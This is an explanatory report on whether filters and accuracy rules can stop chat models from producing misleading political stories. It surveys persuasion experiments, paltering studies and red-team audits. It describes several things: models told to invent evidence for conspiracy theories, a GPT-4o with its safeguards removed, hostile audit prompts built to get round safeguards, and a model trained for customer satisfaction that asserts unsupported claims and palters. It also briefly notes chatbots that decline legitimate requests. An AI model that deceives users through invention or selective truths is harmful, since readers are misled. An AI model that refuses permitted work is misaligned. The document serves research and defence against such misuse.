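For the invented town, evidence supports statements 1 to 7 but not statement 8, the secret plan. The article scores 7/8 = 0.875, so it passes a filter that accepts scores of 0.8 or higher. The average gives the plan the same weight as each of the other seven claims, although those claims are there to make readers believe the plan. If the writer only implies the plan, the software finds just the seven supported claims and the article scores 1.

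An honest letter can score lower than the misleading article. Suppose the shopkeeper writes a letter that repeats statements 1 to 5 and adds that sales have fallen since the cameras arrived, which only the shop's own accounts could confirm. The software finds support for five of the six claims, so the letter scores 0.83.

Other rules don't use an average, but they have their own drawbacks. Fact-checking software often gives one of three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". In the table, statement 8 and the shopkeeper's sales figures are assumed to get "not enough evidence".

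| Rule | Article stating the plan | Article implying the plan | Shopkeeper's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if the score is at least 0.8 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Block if evidence refutes any claim | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Block if any claim lacks support | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |

No way of adding up the verdicts can separate the article from the shopkeeper's letter, because the software has given their main claims the same verdict. If a company counts the article's conclusion, statement 8, for as much as the other seven statements together, the article's score drops to 0.5. The letter's score also drops to 0.5, because its main point, the lost sales, gets the same extra weight.

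### Missing evidence and secret motives

A person would treat those two claims differently, because shopkeepers know their own sales, while the writer of the article has no obvious way of knowing about a secret plan. A filter could check how the writer might know something, but it would have to judge the source as well as search for documents.

Claims about motives are hard to check even when documents are plentiful. Council minutes can show that the stated purpose of the cameras was to reduce congestion, but not that no councillor had another purpose. Software that accepts the official purpose as a refutation will also reject true accusations, as it would have in the first weeks of Bridgegate.

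A search can also return bad evidence. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published so little that unreliable ones dominate the search results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a small audit from April 2025. Researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. The researchers also measured how often the chatbots cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin.

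Chat models cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. No question about a widely debunked claim led to a Pravda citation. Most of the 34 answers did not endorse the claim. Of those, two-thirds warned that it was unverified or linked it to disinformation, and the rest presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

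The audit tested chatbots that answer questions rather than filters, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot, but a filter that searches the web depends on the same sources. A small town with no local newspaper is a data void. If someone publishes the article about the secret plan on several websites, a later search for evidence may find little else.

### Old and new claims under the same system

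To find out whether novelty itself weakens a filter, researchers would have to run the same filter on known and new stories that are otherwise alike. No one seems to have published such a test for whole narratives. The closest substitute is an experiment on single claims in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. They asked each of six models to fact-check every claim in writing from memory, then compared the model's evidence with the evidence the professionals had used. If the two were similar enough by three measures, the claim counted as one the model could already check. Between 17 and 29 per cent of the claims fell into this group, depending on the model.

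Some of the new claims could be checked against known facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Models didn't need to look this up, because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30. A claim about an invented town's secret plan is harder to check because no birth date or constitutional rule contradicts it.

He and colleagues then gave each model the same fact-checking software, DEFAME, which searches the web for text and images before reaching a verdict. The table shows how often the verdict was correct.

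| Model | Claims it could already check | Other claims | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.0% | 52.9% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 55.6% | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71.4% | 60.9% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 74.6% | 66.8% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9% | 52.9% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 74.6% | 63.7% | 10.9 |

Every model did worse on claims that were new to it, although the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. The two models studied more closely also changed direction more often in their searches when a claim was new, as would be expected if the searches had less information to guide them.

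The drop is moderate, and memory may not explain all of it, because claims about old laws and past events may have better evidence online. The sorting was also rough, since two of the three similarity measures agreed with human judges on only 76 and 82 per cent of a sample.

The absolute scores are more worrying than the drop. He and colleagues tested six models on 154 claims that were new to all of them, and the best accuracy was 63.6 per cent. The professionals had judged 68 per cent of these claims false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right more often than any of the models. Because such a program would be useless, the researchers preferred a measure that gives equal weight to each verdict, on which the best model scored 55.9 out of 100. The professionals themselves had found too little evidence for a verdict on almost a fifth of the claims. These models are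 about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

Other evidence is less direct. *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) found that common misinformation detectors scored up to 49.7 per cent lower on claims that a model had reworked than on the originals. However, another model judged whether each reworked claim was true, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may have been labelling errors. The reworked claims also mostly stayed close to their original topics, and the researchers left entirely new ones to future work.

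*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) offers some evidence that models can also catch new stories. It tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items, 342 real and 254 fake, published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o classified 74.5 per cent correctly when simply asked, and 83.9 per cent when several copies of the model debated each item first. Answering "real" every time would have scored 57 per cent, so GPT-4o could evidently detect many fakes that it had never read about. But all the fakes came from an official Chinese website for dispelling rumours, so the test included only fakes that somebody had already recognized as false.

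How much novelty matters depends on the filter. Claim matching fails on new claims by design. A category filter without a category for false content misses both old and new falsehoods. Based on the results of He and colleagues, filters that look up evidence plausibly do five to eleven points worse on new claims than on old ones when each claim is checked singly. A narrative that relies on suggestion could be harder still to catch, but that is a guess until someone tests matched pairs of old and new stories.

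### Why a good filter still raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate filter has trouble picking out deceptive texts when they are rare. Suppose users ask a chat model for 1,000,000 political texts, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and a filter correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the deceptive texts and the rest.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
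| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter finds 950 of the 1,000 deceptive texts, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 999,000 honest ones. Of the 50,900 texts it flags, under 2 per cent are deceptive. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of all texts that are deceptive (0.001 in the example), s is the share of deceptive texts that the filter flags (0.95 in the example), and f is the share of honest texts that it flags (0.05 in the example).

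An accuracy of 95 per cent is generous for new political stories. The debating copies of GPT-4o were right about 84 per cent of the time overall. A filter with 84 per cent accuracy on both deceptive and honest texts would flag 160,680 texts, and only about 0.5 per cent of them would be deceptive. For half the flags to be correct while still catching 950 deceptive texts, a filter could wrongly flag only 950 honest ones, so it would have to classify about 99.9 per cent of honest texts correctly.

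The figure of 1,000 deceptive texts is invented, and a different figure would change the results. If a tenth of the texts were deceptive, about 68 per cent of those flagged by the same 95 per cent filter would be deceptive. A lot of accounts already under suspicion might realistically produce deceptive texts at that one-in-ten rate, but the general public is unlikely to.

Filters for known falsehoods can also raise fewer false alarms. A matching filter can flag only text that closely resembles a recorded claim, which few honest texts about other subjects will do, so it can keep the false-alarm rate f very low. The main false alarms will be news reports and fact-checks that repeat the claim in order to discuss it. A filter for new stories has no recorded claim to match, so it must look for suspicion, hints and weak evidence, which also appear in a great deal of honest political writing.

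A company that blocked every flagged text in the first example would turn away 49,950 honest requests to stop 950 deceptive ones. It could have people review the flags instead, but at two minutes each, 50,900 reviews would take about 1,700 hours. It would be faster to have the model rewrite each flagged article to separate the evidence from the speculation. This would do little harm to an honest writer, but someone who wanted the misleading version could ignore the rewrite.

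### Half-truths, omissions and the stories nobody flags

Human fact-checkers often find that a claim is neither true nor false. Chong and colleagues collected 22,408 rulings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization that uses a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Nearly 30 per cent were "Half True" or "Mostly True". The researchers combined these two levels into one, and the three false levels into another, because their detectors could not distinguish between them in early tests. This is discouraging for filters, since the differences between the middle levels often depend on missing context.

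To detect a misleading omission, software has to work out what readers will conclude, find a relevant fact the writer left out, and judge whether readers would still reach that conclusion if they knew that fact. For example, if a writer left out why Oxfordshire County Council withheld its traffic journey times, software could find the reason in the council's report.

The invented town is a harder case. An article that implies the secret plan omits the fact that nothing connects the conference to the cameras. Probably no web page mentions this, because people seldom deny a connection that nobody has alleged. The software would have to detect, without a source to check against, that the seven facts do not support the conclusion.

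True but misleading stories can do more harm in total than false ones. Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* describes research on this by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) in *Science*. They compared vaccine stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false on Facebook with unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines.

The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Headlines suggesting that vaccines could harm health lowered that intention most reliably, whether or not the suggestion was well founded. They then used these results and text-analysis software to predict the effect of every vaccine headline that more than 100 people had viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the US rollout.

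The flagged stories were more persuasive to those who saw them, but they received only 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that the unflagged stories reduced vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points overall, 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. They also estimated that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the unflagged stories.

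The most influential headline, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health officials were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. That was over six times the views of all the flagged stories combined.

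Nearly all of the figure of 46 comes from the difference in audience, so it does not measure how much more dangerous a misleading truth is than a lie. Part of that difference may reflect successful fact-checking, because platforms often remove flagged stories quickly. The estimate of 3 million people relies on survey answers and predictions, not a count of actual vaccinations. None of the stories came from a chat model, and most of the unflagged ones were ordinary journalism, so the research does not directly apply to invented conspiracies.

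Judging a filter by the number of falsehoods it stops can be misleading, because the filter could block every flagged vaccine story and still leave almost all of the estimated effect in place. To remove the rest, it would have had to block an accurate headline about a real death and a real investigation. Rand advised headline writers to ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression, as well as whether it is false. An editor can follow that advice without withholding the news by adding missing context, such as how rarely such deaths occur.

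## Requiring accuracy, and misleading with true statements

A filter checks an article after the model has written it. An accuracy constraint acts earlier, by limiting the model to truthful statements through an instruction or a habit learned in training. It doesn't need a list of known falsehoods, so it could apply to a new story. But the seven true statements about the invented town would satisfy it, even though a writer can use them to suggest a secret plan.

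*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The experiments tested how well chat models can talk people into conspiracy theories, and whether telling a model to be truthful prevents it.

### Persuading people who were unsure

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and gave reasons for both believing and doubting it. A model checked that the answer expressed uncertainty, and the survey showed the participant a one-sentence summary of the theory. The participant rated the summary from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain". Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue. This limit left room for their belief to move in either direction, and it avoided comparing firm believers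 with firm sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

Software then randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the model had instructions to make the most compelling case it could and explicit permission to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the sentence again. Those who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction and gave a third rating.

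The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first used a version that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an accuracy constraint.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Tried to argue for the theory when told to | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against |
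|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 97% | up 13.6 points | down about 12 |
| Standard safeguards | 814 | 97% | up 11.9 points | down about 13 |
| Standard safeguards and accuracy constraint | 818 | 85% | up about 4.6 points | down about 11 |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for a conspiracy theory just as readily with them as without them, and the 1.7-point gap in its effect on belief was not statistically significant.

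Some people changed their minds dramatically, though this was unusual. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after the model without safeguards cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings. In the first experiment, 8 per cent of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16 per cent of those who heard the case against moved at least 40 points away.

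Participants did not penalize the model for misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for a theory at 4.1 out of 5 on average and its arguments against at 3.8. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among those who had heard the case for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model's arguments for a theory agreed with their own views.

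### Whether truth has an advantage of its own

Two other studies suggest that people are bad at telling when a model's claims are made up. If people were good at it, an accuracy constraint would matter less, because false arguments would fail anyway.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change participants' views on British policy issues. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in their effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants who read a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation of 0.05).

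Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss some of their answers with a model. One version of the model always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the reliable one. Arguing for the right answer helped the model persuade participants only when they were already very confident in their own answers.

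A resident who reads about a council's secret plan is like the second group, because nobody will reveal the correct answer afterward. Readers therefore can't be relied on as a substitute for an accuracy constraint.

### What the constraint changed

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Another model, with web access, scored the accuracy of the claims in all the conversations from 0 to 100. Claims supporting a conspiracy theory averaged 77 with standard GPT-4o and 90 with the constraint, about the same as the 91 for claims against the theories.

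The constraint weakened the case for the theories much more than the case against them. This was partly because GPT-4o stopped arguing for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory and turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points among participants in such conversations.

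These reversals pull down the average, so the figure of 4.6 points understates how persuasive the model was when it kept to its task. The average combines both kinds of conversation:

average change = share that argued for the theory × their change + share that did not × their change

4.6 = 0.85 × change + 0.15 × (−14.4)

Solving this gives a change of about 8 points for the conversations in which the model argued for the theory, roughly two-thirds of the effect of standard GPT-4o. A truthful model that keeps trying to persuade is therefore still fairly persuasive, and much of the constraint's benefit came from conversations in which the facts led the model to argue against the theory instead.

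The comparison with the second experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers had not registered the third experiment in advance and call its results exploratory. They did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, and the average age fell from about 59 to 48. Arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both, which suggests that the two groups were similarly open to persuasion. The instructions also changed in two ways. Removing permission to make things up might have been enough to make standard GPT-4o more accurate, and few users who want an article would think to give such permission.

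### Four newer models

The fourth experiment tested the safeguards of newer models on 1,272 people, again with permission to invent evidence and without an accuracy constraint.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory when told to |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% |

Three of the four newer models were about as willing as GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, so safeguards had not generally improved on this task. GPT-5.2 was the exception, which shows that a company can release a widely used model that usually won't do so. The newer models also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as standard GPT-4o. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the extra length could make a compliant model more persuasive.

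Claude's result seems odd given another early 2026 test by some of the same researchers. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Anthropic had evidently trained Claude to refuse persuasion on extreme topics, but the refusals did not extend to conspiracy theories.

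All four companies have released newer models since, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test on them. GPT-5.2's result may not hold for its successors or for other tasks. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrote up all of Yu and colleagues' invented claims, though these were mostly harmless.

### Correcting the belief afterward

After the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. This copy rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below its original level.

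So people can abandon a belief that a model has just given them, but the conditions here were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, reached everyone, and addressed what each person had read. Participants also knew that the researchers had misled them, and some may have lowered their ratings because the researchers clearly expected them to. Corrections usually achieve less. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't fully erase it.

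A new story is also hard to correct because there may be little evidence to correct it with. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied this after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, they recruited people who already suspected a conspiracy and had a model try to talk them out of it. Compared with a conversation about something else, this reduced belief in the participants' own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It also worked better than a plain list of the known facts.

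Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. In those conversations, the model's replies contained fewer facts and arguments than its replies to old conspiracy theories. They contained more calls for caution while so little was known, more questions about what evidence would change people's minds, and more referrals to credible sources. The same approach could work for the invented town, where no fact-check exists. But it would have to reach the readers, and few people who have read an alarming article will then use a chatbot designed to argue them out of believing it.

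The effect of one conversation may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later and found that the models' effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not study conspiracy theories, and someone who keeps reading similar articles might not return to their old view.

### How true statements mislead

Belief in the conspiracy theories rose even when nearly everything the model wrote was accurate. Costello and colleagues found that, in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 13.4 points with safeguards removed, 9.7 with standard safeguards and 8.2 with the accuracy constraint. They did not randomly assign accuracy within an experiment, so these conversations may have covered theories with more real evidence behind them. One topic was the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, and becoming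 more open to that idea after reading accurate facts is not necessarily a mistake.

For the clearly false theories, the researchers think the model was paltering. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had already pointed out that a system limited to true statements could still mislead by cherry-picking facts, leaving others out, or inviting conclusions the facts do not justify.

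A small calculation shows why selection works even on a careful reader. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the invented town's council has a secret plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. An article mentions three suggestive facts, such as the consultant's appearance at the climate conference, and the reader considers each one twice as likely if the plan exists as if it doesn't. If the facts are independent of one another, the reader should multiply the odds by 2 for each:

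odds = 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9

These odds correspond to a probability of 47 per cent. Now suppose the article has left out two other facts: the council has promised to drop the scheme if traffic does not fall, and residents can still drive to every district by another road. The reader would consider each of these facts a tenth as likely if there were a plan to confine people as if there were no such plan.

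odds = 8/9 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 8/900

The probability is now just under 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but in both cases the reader draws a reasonable conclusion from the facts supplied. The writer misled the reader by choosing which facts to supply. A reader who knew the writer had picked only suggestive facts would discount them, so paltering works best on people who trust the source.

Missing context can also change how readers understand a fact. "Drivers without a permit receive a fine" sounds more threatening if the article omits that permits are free. The order of statements can mislead too. If the article describes the conference speakers' calls for fewer car journeys and then immediately turns to the cameras, readers may assume, without being told, that the calls led to the cameras.

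True statements can mislead models as well. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. The models read posts made from true fragments that did not establish the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 accepted the posts as support more than 65 per cent of the time. For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he had been the first victim, which neither fact showed.

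Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent even when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reasoning along with the posts. A rumour in this test could still turn out to be true, so the figures measure acceptance without sufficient evidence, not belief in falsehoods. They cast doubt on any safeguard that relies on a model to notice when an article's conclusion does not follow.

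### Requiring a supported conclusion

An accuracy constraint of the kind Costello and colleagues used applies to statements. For an article with statements s₁ to sₙ, it requires:

every statement sᵢ is true

A constraint on conclusions would have to compare two probabilities. If c is the conclusion that readers are likely to draw, the article should satisfy:

P(c | article) ≈ P(c | all available evidence)

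An article should leave readers about as confident in its conclusion as they would be if they knew everything relevant. The article about the secret plan passes the first test but fails this one, because it left the reader in the calculation 47 per cent confident when the full evidence justified less than 1 per cent.

GPT-4o's instructions partly addressed the second requirement. They required "factual veracity/logical accuracy", which should rule out an argument whose conclusion does not follow. But they also required successful persuasion, and the model could make each sentence true while the argument as a whole remained misleading.

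Removing false details does not necessarily remove a false impression. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts exaggerated how many people had been arrested for arson. Some models dropped the inflated number but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. In another test, the posts' misleading wording was enough to make models produce the arrest story even when the training text kept the number at 24.

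Hu and colleagues built a monitor that comes closer to checking conclusions. A model decides whether each post supports the conclusion directly or only with an added assumption, and the monitor gives a warning if no post supports it directly. When four models received this assessment along with the same posts, the accuracy of their decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

In the invented town, none of the seven true statements directly supports the secret plan, so the monitor should give a warning. It would probably also warn about good journalism that infers a real plot, such as Bridgegate, from several separate facts. The monitor separated rumours from ordinary reports more clearly when the claim concerned a single fact, such as a number or someone's identity, but a secret plan involves several people, a motive and a cover story.

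The researchers also told the monitor which conclusion to check. A safeguard for new stories would have to identify the conclusion from the article, and would face the same difficulties as a filter that looks for misleading omissions.

The company might avoid some of this with a more modest rule, instructing the model to state any serious accusation openly and describe the evidence for it, including what is missing. In an article about the consultant, the model would then have to write that nothing connects the conference to the cameras. The rule would be a small burden on honest users, because the shopkeeper can say that the sales figures come from the shop's own accounts and the reporter can separate what is known from what is suspected. Costello and colleagues did not test such a rule, and a model that fails to detect an implied accusation would not apply it.

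Jones and Bergen note that any rule about accuracy also needs an exception for fiction. Without one, the model could not write the short story in which the mayor confesses.

### Familiar theories and new ones

The participants in these experiments chose theories they had already heard of. Nearly half of their descriptions did not fit any of the common topics, but the rest included subjects such as the Kennedy assassination, the Moon landing and 9/11. GPT-4o's training text must have contained a lot of evidence against these theories, which probably helps explain why the accuracy constraint worked. When the model had to write accurately about a famous theory, it repeatedly produced refutations and sometimes ended up arguing against the theory.

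The model would find no refutation for the invented town. The only true statements available would be the seven harmless ones and whatever else the user supplies, and a user who wants a misleading article will not supply the reassuring facts. The model would have less material for its case, but also fewer reasons to abandon it. The accuracy constraint would probably stop it from inventing a whistleblower or forging a document, but would probably reduce insinuation less than it did in the experiment. This is a guess, because Costello and colleagues did not test theories made up for the purpose. Testers could check it by repeating the third experiment with invented towns.

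Accuracy scores would also be harder to trust. The scoring model's verdicts agree well with those of professional fact-checkers, but it relies on web searches, and there may be little reliable information online about a small town.

### Who decides whether to require accuracy

The accuracy constraint in the third experiment was a few lines of instructions, which an app developer can leave out. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot spot inaccurate claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models. A political campaign has little reason to add an instruction that could cut its model's effect by more than half.

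Campaigns may also lower accuracy without intending to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that telling models to persuade by giving a lot of information made their claims less accurate. The drop was larger in GPT-4.5 and a newer version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive models tested, than in an older version of GPT-4o. A developer who chose instructions only for their persuasiveness could end up with a less accurate model.

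The company that makes the model could instead train it to be accurate, so that app developers could not remove the constraint by deleting a sentence. The result would depend on what the training rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When one model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9 per cent of cases before the training and 84.5 per cent afterward. Its estimates of what was true had not become much worse, but its answers followed them less closely.

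Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. On their measure of how well a purchase served the customer, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed just over 0.5. These models are small and old, and companies now train for much more than immediate satisfaction. The customers who rated the assistant highly could not know what it had left out, so a company that wants to train against paltering needs judges who can see the omitted facts.

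## What red-team tests and audits show and miss

Most published tests of chat models use falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked, so their judges do not have to work out what a story leaves out. Companies run such tests as red-teaming, often before a release, and outside groups run them as audits of products the public uses.

### How testers arrive at a score

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news websites and keeps a catalogue of false claims, regularly audits the leading chatbots. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, its analysts choose ten claims from the catalogue and write three prompts about each, so each chatbot receives 30 prompts. An "innocent" user asks a neutral question about the claim. A second user assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign actor" tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes by trying to get round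 its safeguards.

Analysts grade every answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

The failure rate depends on which answers count as failures. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, reported 330 answers from 11 chatbots in June 2025. Of these, 198 debunked the claim, 94 repeated it and 38 were non-responses. The failure rate was 28 per cent if only the repeated claims counted and 40 per cent if the non-responses counted too.

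This choice can even reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared two audits a year apart:

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond to it | 31% | 0% |
| Either of these | 49% | 35% |

The title is accurate, but under the stricter pass mark the chatbots had improved by 14 percentage points. Many had gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

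Neither pass mark suits every kind of request. A chatbot that won't discuss a rumour gives little help to a reader who asks about it, so it is reasonable to count a non-response as a failure. But when a user asks for a fake article, the safeguard is meant to produce a refusal, and the stricter pass mark would count a bare refusal as a failure. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

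The choice of claims matters about as much. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that the failure rate fell from 40 per cent in June 2025 to 25 per cent a month later. The 11 chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. June's claims concerned fast-moving events such as the war between Israel and Iran. Some respectable newspapers had repeated one false claim, that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, and six of the 11 chatbots presented it as fact.

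Language also affects the results. Lin and Blachez reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (July 2026) that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 24 per cent of answers in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. They repeated false claims about Taiwan more often than false claims about the West (35 per cent against 20), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news. These rates exclude the hostile prompts.

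Scores for a single chatbot are less reliable because they come from so few answers. Meta AI repeated false claims in two of 20 answers in English (10 per cent) and five of 20 in Mandarin (25 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Questions and hostile requests

Critics have told NewsGuard that its leading and hostile prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is deliberate, since some real users have an agenda and some are propagandists. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but a weaker reason to average the results for all three prompt types into one number.

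An average failure rate can hide large differences between types of prompt. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the war in Iran. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, reported that it repeated them 50 per cent of the time overall in English. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* broke this down into about 10 per cent for neutral questions, 60 per cent for leading questions and 80 per cent for hostile requests.

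An audit of voice assistants shows a similar pattern. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, using neutral, leading and hostile prompts. The hostile prompts asked for a script that narrated the claim as if it were true. ChatGPT and Gemini together repeated the claim in 19 of 40 answers to hostile prompts and in 8 of 80 answers to the others. Some of the scripts sounded like real radio news.

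Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims. Amazon credited its partnerships with news organizations and guardrails throughout the product. Access to good reporting would help Alexa+ answer questions, but it does not explain why Alexa+ would refuse to write a script. Blachez and colleagues did not ask for any honest scripts, so Alexa+ may refuse to write all fake-sounding radio segments, including those a drama teacher might want.

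### NewsGuard's 28 per cent and NPR's three quarters

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The public summary doesn't break this rate down by neutral, leading and hostile prompts. If the chatbots behaved like Le Chat and the voice assistants, the rate was well below 28 per cent for neutral questions and well above it for hostile requests.

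In a related test seven months later, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to see how chatbots handled 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) called surprisingly good.

| | NewsGuard, January 2026 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
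| Chatbots | 11 | 6 |
| Falsehoods | 10 on topics in the news | 15 from three states or their allies |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and hostile | Neutral and leading |
| Counted in the failure rate | Repeating the claim | Anything short of a full debunk |
| Failure rate | More than 28% | About 25% |

The two audits found similar failure rates, although one presented its result as a warning and the other as reassuring. The rates measure different things. NPR tested whether chatbots give good answers to people who ask about a falsehood. NewsGuard also included requests to produce the falsehood, which test whether a chatbot will help someone deceive others.

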